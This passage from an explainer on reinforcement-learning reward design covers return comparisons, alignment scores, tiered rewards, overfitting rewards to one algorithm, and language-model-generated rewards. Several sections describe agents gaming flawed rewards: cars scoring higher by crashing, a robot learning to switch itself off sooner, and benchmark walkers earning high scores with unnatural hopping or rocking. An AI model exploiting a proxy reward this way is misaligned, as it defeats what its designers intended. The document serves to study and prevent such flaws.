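| Completion penalty | −30 | −120 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Step penalty | −15 | −60 | −100 | −100 | −1 |
| Charge per undelivered parcel per step | −30 | −120 | −205 | −300 | −3 |
| Same charge, continued to step 100 after a shutdown | −30 | −120 | −205 | −300 | −300 |

Only the discounted bonus at γ = 0.99 and the last penalty rank the behaviours in the intended order. Every reward except the undiscounted bonus ranks fast delivery above slow delivery, so most of the faults appear only when the designer also compares the incomplete behaviours.

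A reward that passes this test has been checked only for the times on the list. If the slow robot took five times as long, and the deadline were extended to match, its discounted bonus at γ = 0.99 would drop to 0.55. Delivering only the easy parcel would then earn more.

### Cars that earned more by crashing

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of comparison to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared two cars, one that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the car that crashes the higher return.

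They also tested how much risk each reward tolerates. Let G be the return of an outcome. A gamble that succeeds with probability p is exactly as good as a safe alternative when

p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(failure) = G(safe)

Suppose the parcel robot can either deliver slowly and safely or take a shortcut that leads to fast delivery or an immediate breakdown with nothing delivered. Under the inverse-time reward, the shortcut is worth taking if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. The threshold is 75% for the discounted bonus at γ = 0.99 and 67% for the parcel charge that continues after a breakdown. To raise the parcel charge's threshold to 95%, a designer would have to increase the total penalty for a breakdown from 300 to 1,830.

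Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that, under even the strictest of the nine driving rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

One objection is that a heavy crash penalty may teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or using a crash penalty that starts small and rises to its true value as the agent improves. Either would make learning easier without leaving a dangerous reward at the end of training.

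### A score for agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some recorded attempts, the reward's returns give a second ranking, and the coefficient compares every pair:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1. For the parcel robot's step penalty, P = 5, Q = 3 and X = Y = 1, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. The undiscounted bonus scores 0.94, the inverse-time reward 0.78 and the completion penalty −0.78.

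A reward can score fairly high and still have a serious fault, because the score weights every pair equally. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A policy that crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. The reward still scores 0.67, since five of the six pairs are in the right order. Checking which behaviour ranks first and examining each reversed pair is safer than relying on the score.

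The score helped eleven practitioners choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid task. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time from the rewards alone, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. Twelve ranked attempts gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, provided the twelve showed varied behaviour. However, the ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it was cleaner than a real expert's judgment would be.

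In a later study that used a person's judgments, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score, and 20% if not. With only five or six designers per group, both averages are uncertain by almost 20 percentage points. Designers who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues developed a smooth version of the score that a program can maximise directly.

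Adding potential-based shaping or multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the score unchanged, provided the attempts being compared start from the same state. The score is therefore useful for judging which behavior a reward favors, but not how easily an agent can learn from it.

### Counting attempts that differ

A designer can check for a learning signal by running the untrained policy and counting how often attempts from the same starting point earn different returns. Suppose the untrained robot delivers the easy parcel in 10% of attempts and never delivers the other two. A single bonus for delivering all three gives every attempt a return of 0. With a bonus per parcel, returns differ in 57% of groups of eight attempts, according to the usable-group formula for language models. A charge per undelivered parcel does no better than the bonus per parcel, because every attempt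 that delivers nothing still gets the same return of −300.

Differences in return between sampled attempts can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. If the untrained robot sometimes hits its off switch, a step penalty produces varied returns in nearly every group, and training makes the robot switch off sooner. The designer should therefore rank the behaviours by how desirable they are, then check which sampled attempts earn the most. If the step penalty stops only when the robot reaches the goal, the goal-hit rate used by Vasan and colleagues can test whether the reward provides a learning signal.

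In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tested rewards on stored attempts before trying to shorten a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning with GRPO. They scored eight attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems under different rewards, and called a problem dead if all eight attempts scored the same. The model had solved 56.8% of the problems in all eight attempts and 17.4% in none, so a reward for correctness alone would have left 74% dead.

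They then compared two rewards for short answers. A single length limit for all problems left about 52% of them dead, because correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. A separate limit for each problem, set at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers, left only about 1% dead. That figure seems to exclude problems the model never solved, since they have no correct answers to base a limit on.

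The expected advantage of separate limits did not appear after training. On a different set of competition problems, a simple global length penalty shortened reasoning by 5.9%, compared with 4.5% for the best version with separate limits and 0.3% for the version trained on all the data. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 83%. The separate limits had looked excellent during training, with almost no dead groups and a strong link between shorter answers and higher advantages.

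The limits used in training differed slightly from those in the first check, as they started at each problem's median correct length and tightened over time. Even so, the result shows that plentiful differences in reward are not enough. Jayabahu and Adeleke blame the use of one number to judge about 5,000 tokens, which gives the model little information about where to stop. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Ayoub and colleagues shortened answers by 13% to 22% with a single discounted reward per answer. A high dead share is a sign of wasted computation, but a reward that does better than another on this check may still give worse results in training.

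### Rewards arranged in tiers

Some rewards come with a proof about the behaviour they produce. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024) studied tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid. For a small grid with lava, they drew 1,000 random rewards that followed the obvious rule of giving obstacles the lowest reward, ordinary states a middle one and goals the highest. Of these rewards, 90.5% led to policies that another policy clearly beat.

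Here one policy beats another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, with a strict improvement somewhere. A policy that no other beats in this way is Pareto-optimal. When goals and obstacles both end the task, the best policy is certain to be Pareto-optimal if

obstacle reward < ordinary reward / (1 − γ) < goal reward

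The middle term is the return from wandering forever, so the penalty for hitting an obstacle, like the penalty for quitting, must be larger than the total step penalties avoided.

For tasks with subgoals, Zhou and colleagues divide the states into more tiers and penalise worse tiers much more heavily. At γ = 0.9, their method could give the parcel robot −11.1 per step with no parcels delivered, −1.1 with one, −0.1 with two and 0 with all three. Shutting down would bring a single reward of −111.1, slightly worse than the discounted total for never delivering anything.

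The proof does not cover trade-offs between success and damage. If one policy reaches the goal 95% of the time and breaks the robot 5% of the time, while another manages 80% and 1%, neither is better on both measures, and a tiered reward may favour either. The proof also does not cover how the reward ranks inferior policies. In the parcel example, fast delivery earns about −48, delivering only the easy parcel earns −52, and slow delivery earns −99. The best policy still delivers everything, because carrying on after the first parcel always improves the return, but an agent that stops after the easy parcel could score higher than one that has learned to deliver everything slowly.

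Agents trained with PPO learned three small grid tasks faster with tiered rewards than with a penalty per step, probably in part because the tiers gave extra information about distance to the goal or completed subgoals. Using many tiers can cause numerical problems. At γ = 0.99, the parcel recipe makes the shutdown penalty about a million times the charge for the last parcel, so scaling all rewards to between −1 and 0 nearly erases that charge. Zhou and colleagues suspect this kind of problem in one task where learning slowed with more than five tiers.

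### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

In a survey of 24 practitioners reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had designed their latest reward by adjusting it until training worked. A reward designed this way can overfit, meaning that it works with one algorithm and its settings but fails with others.

Booth and colleagues tested this on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

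They trained ten Q-learning agents with each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The table gives the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The comparisons between algorithms used 107 rewards written by practitioners. DDQN is Q-learning with neural networks, and A2C is a simple actor-critic.

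| What changed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 0.13 |

Chance differences between runs also lower these correlations, and ten runs per reward would not remove all of them. One reward produced 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes with DDQN but only 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap was still large, though smaller, as expected when retesting the most extreme case.

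Booth and colleagues then gave 30 practitioners an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of these, 53% ended with a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least for easy placements, 15 had discarded a reward that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. A discarded reward counted as better if it gave only about four more steps without hunger per episode, so this is a lenient test of overfitting. Some losses were much larger, though. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

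The most common cause of wrong rewards was judging each state by itself. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Calculating the return for that policy would have shown the fault before any training. Overfitting a reward to one algorithm or discount factor is harder to detect by calculation, but short runs with a different algorithm or discount factor can reveal it.

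### Letting a language model propose rewards

Language models can now write many candidate rewards as code, so the hard part is choosing among them rather than writing them. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka, an early system of this kind, matched human experts' rewards in 83% of 29 environments, but it needed many full training runs.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop. A model proposes rewards, a program checks the code, an agent trains on each reward that passes, and the best result goes back to the model for revision. In one round of Eureka, all eight proposals for a robot that had to press a button passed the code check. After a million steps of PPO, the best reward gave 89% success and the worst gave 0%.

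Systems differ mainly in how they select candidates:

- Eureka trains an agent on every candidate and keeps the one with the highest task score.
- CARD first checks whether a candidate ranks stored successes above stored failures.
- RDA has a model that can interpret images rate how fully the trained agent completed the task.
- REvolve keeps a population of candidates and uses human preferences between them.
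- *PROF* (2025) needs no new runs, because it counts how often an expert's recorded attempts outscore other recordings and noisy copies.
- *EvoNav* (2026) uses correlation scores in its first stage and results from training in the next two.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these methods for a racing game in which one full training run takes about ten days. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards, and an alignment score like that of Muslimani and colleagues selected five for shorter training runs. Another model compared the resulting drivers in pairs, and a person commented on the winner.

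Three of ten attempts at the whole process produced a better racer than GT Sophy, which was trained with an expert-designed reward and could already beat top human players. When the language model wrote only one reward per round, one of ten attempts did. Without the person's comments, only three of ten final agents stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track, compared with all ten in the full system. The alignment filter probably contributed little, because Ma and colleagues found that it needed about 100 comparisons to predict the better of two rewards reliably, and each attempt collected at most 40.

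More elaborate selection does not reliably help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices from such systems, and only four clearly improved results. Two of these were simply selecting by task success and keeping the agent version that earned the most reward during training instead of the last one.

Selecting by a benchmark score also carries over any fault in that score. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. Two simple hand-written programs, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, each earned about as much as the trained agents, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward, not the training.
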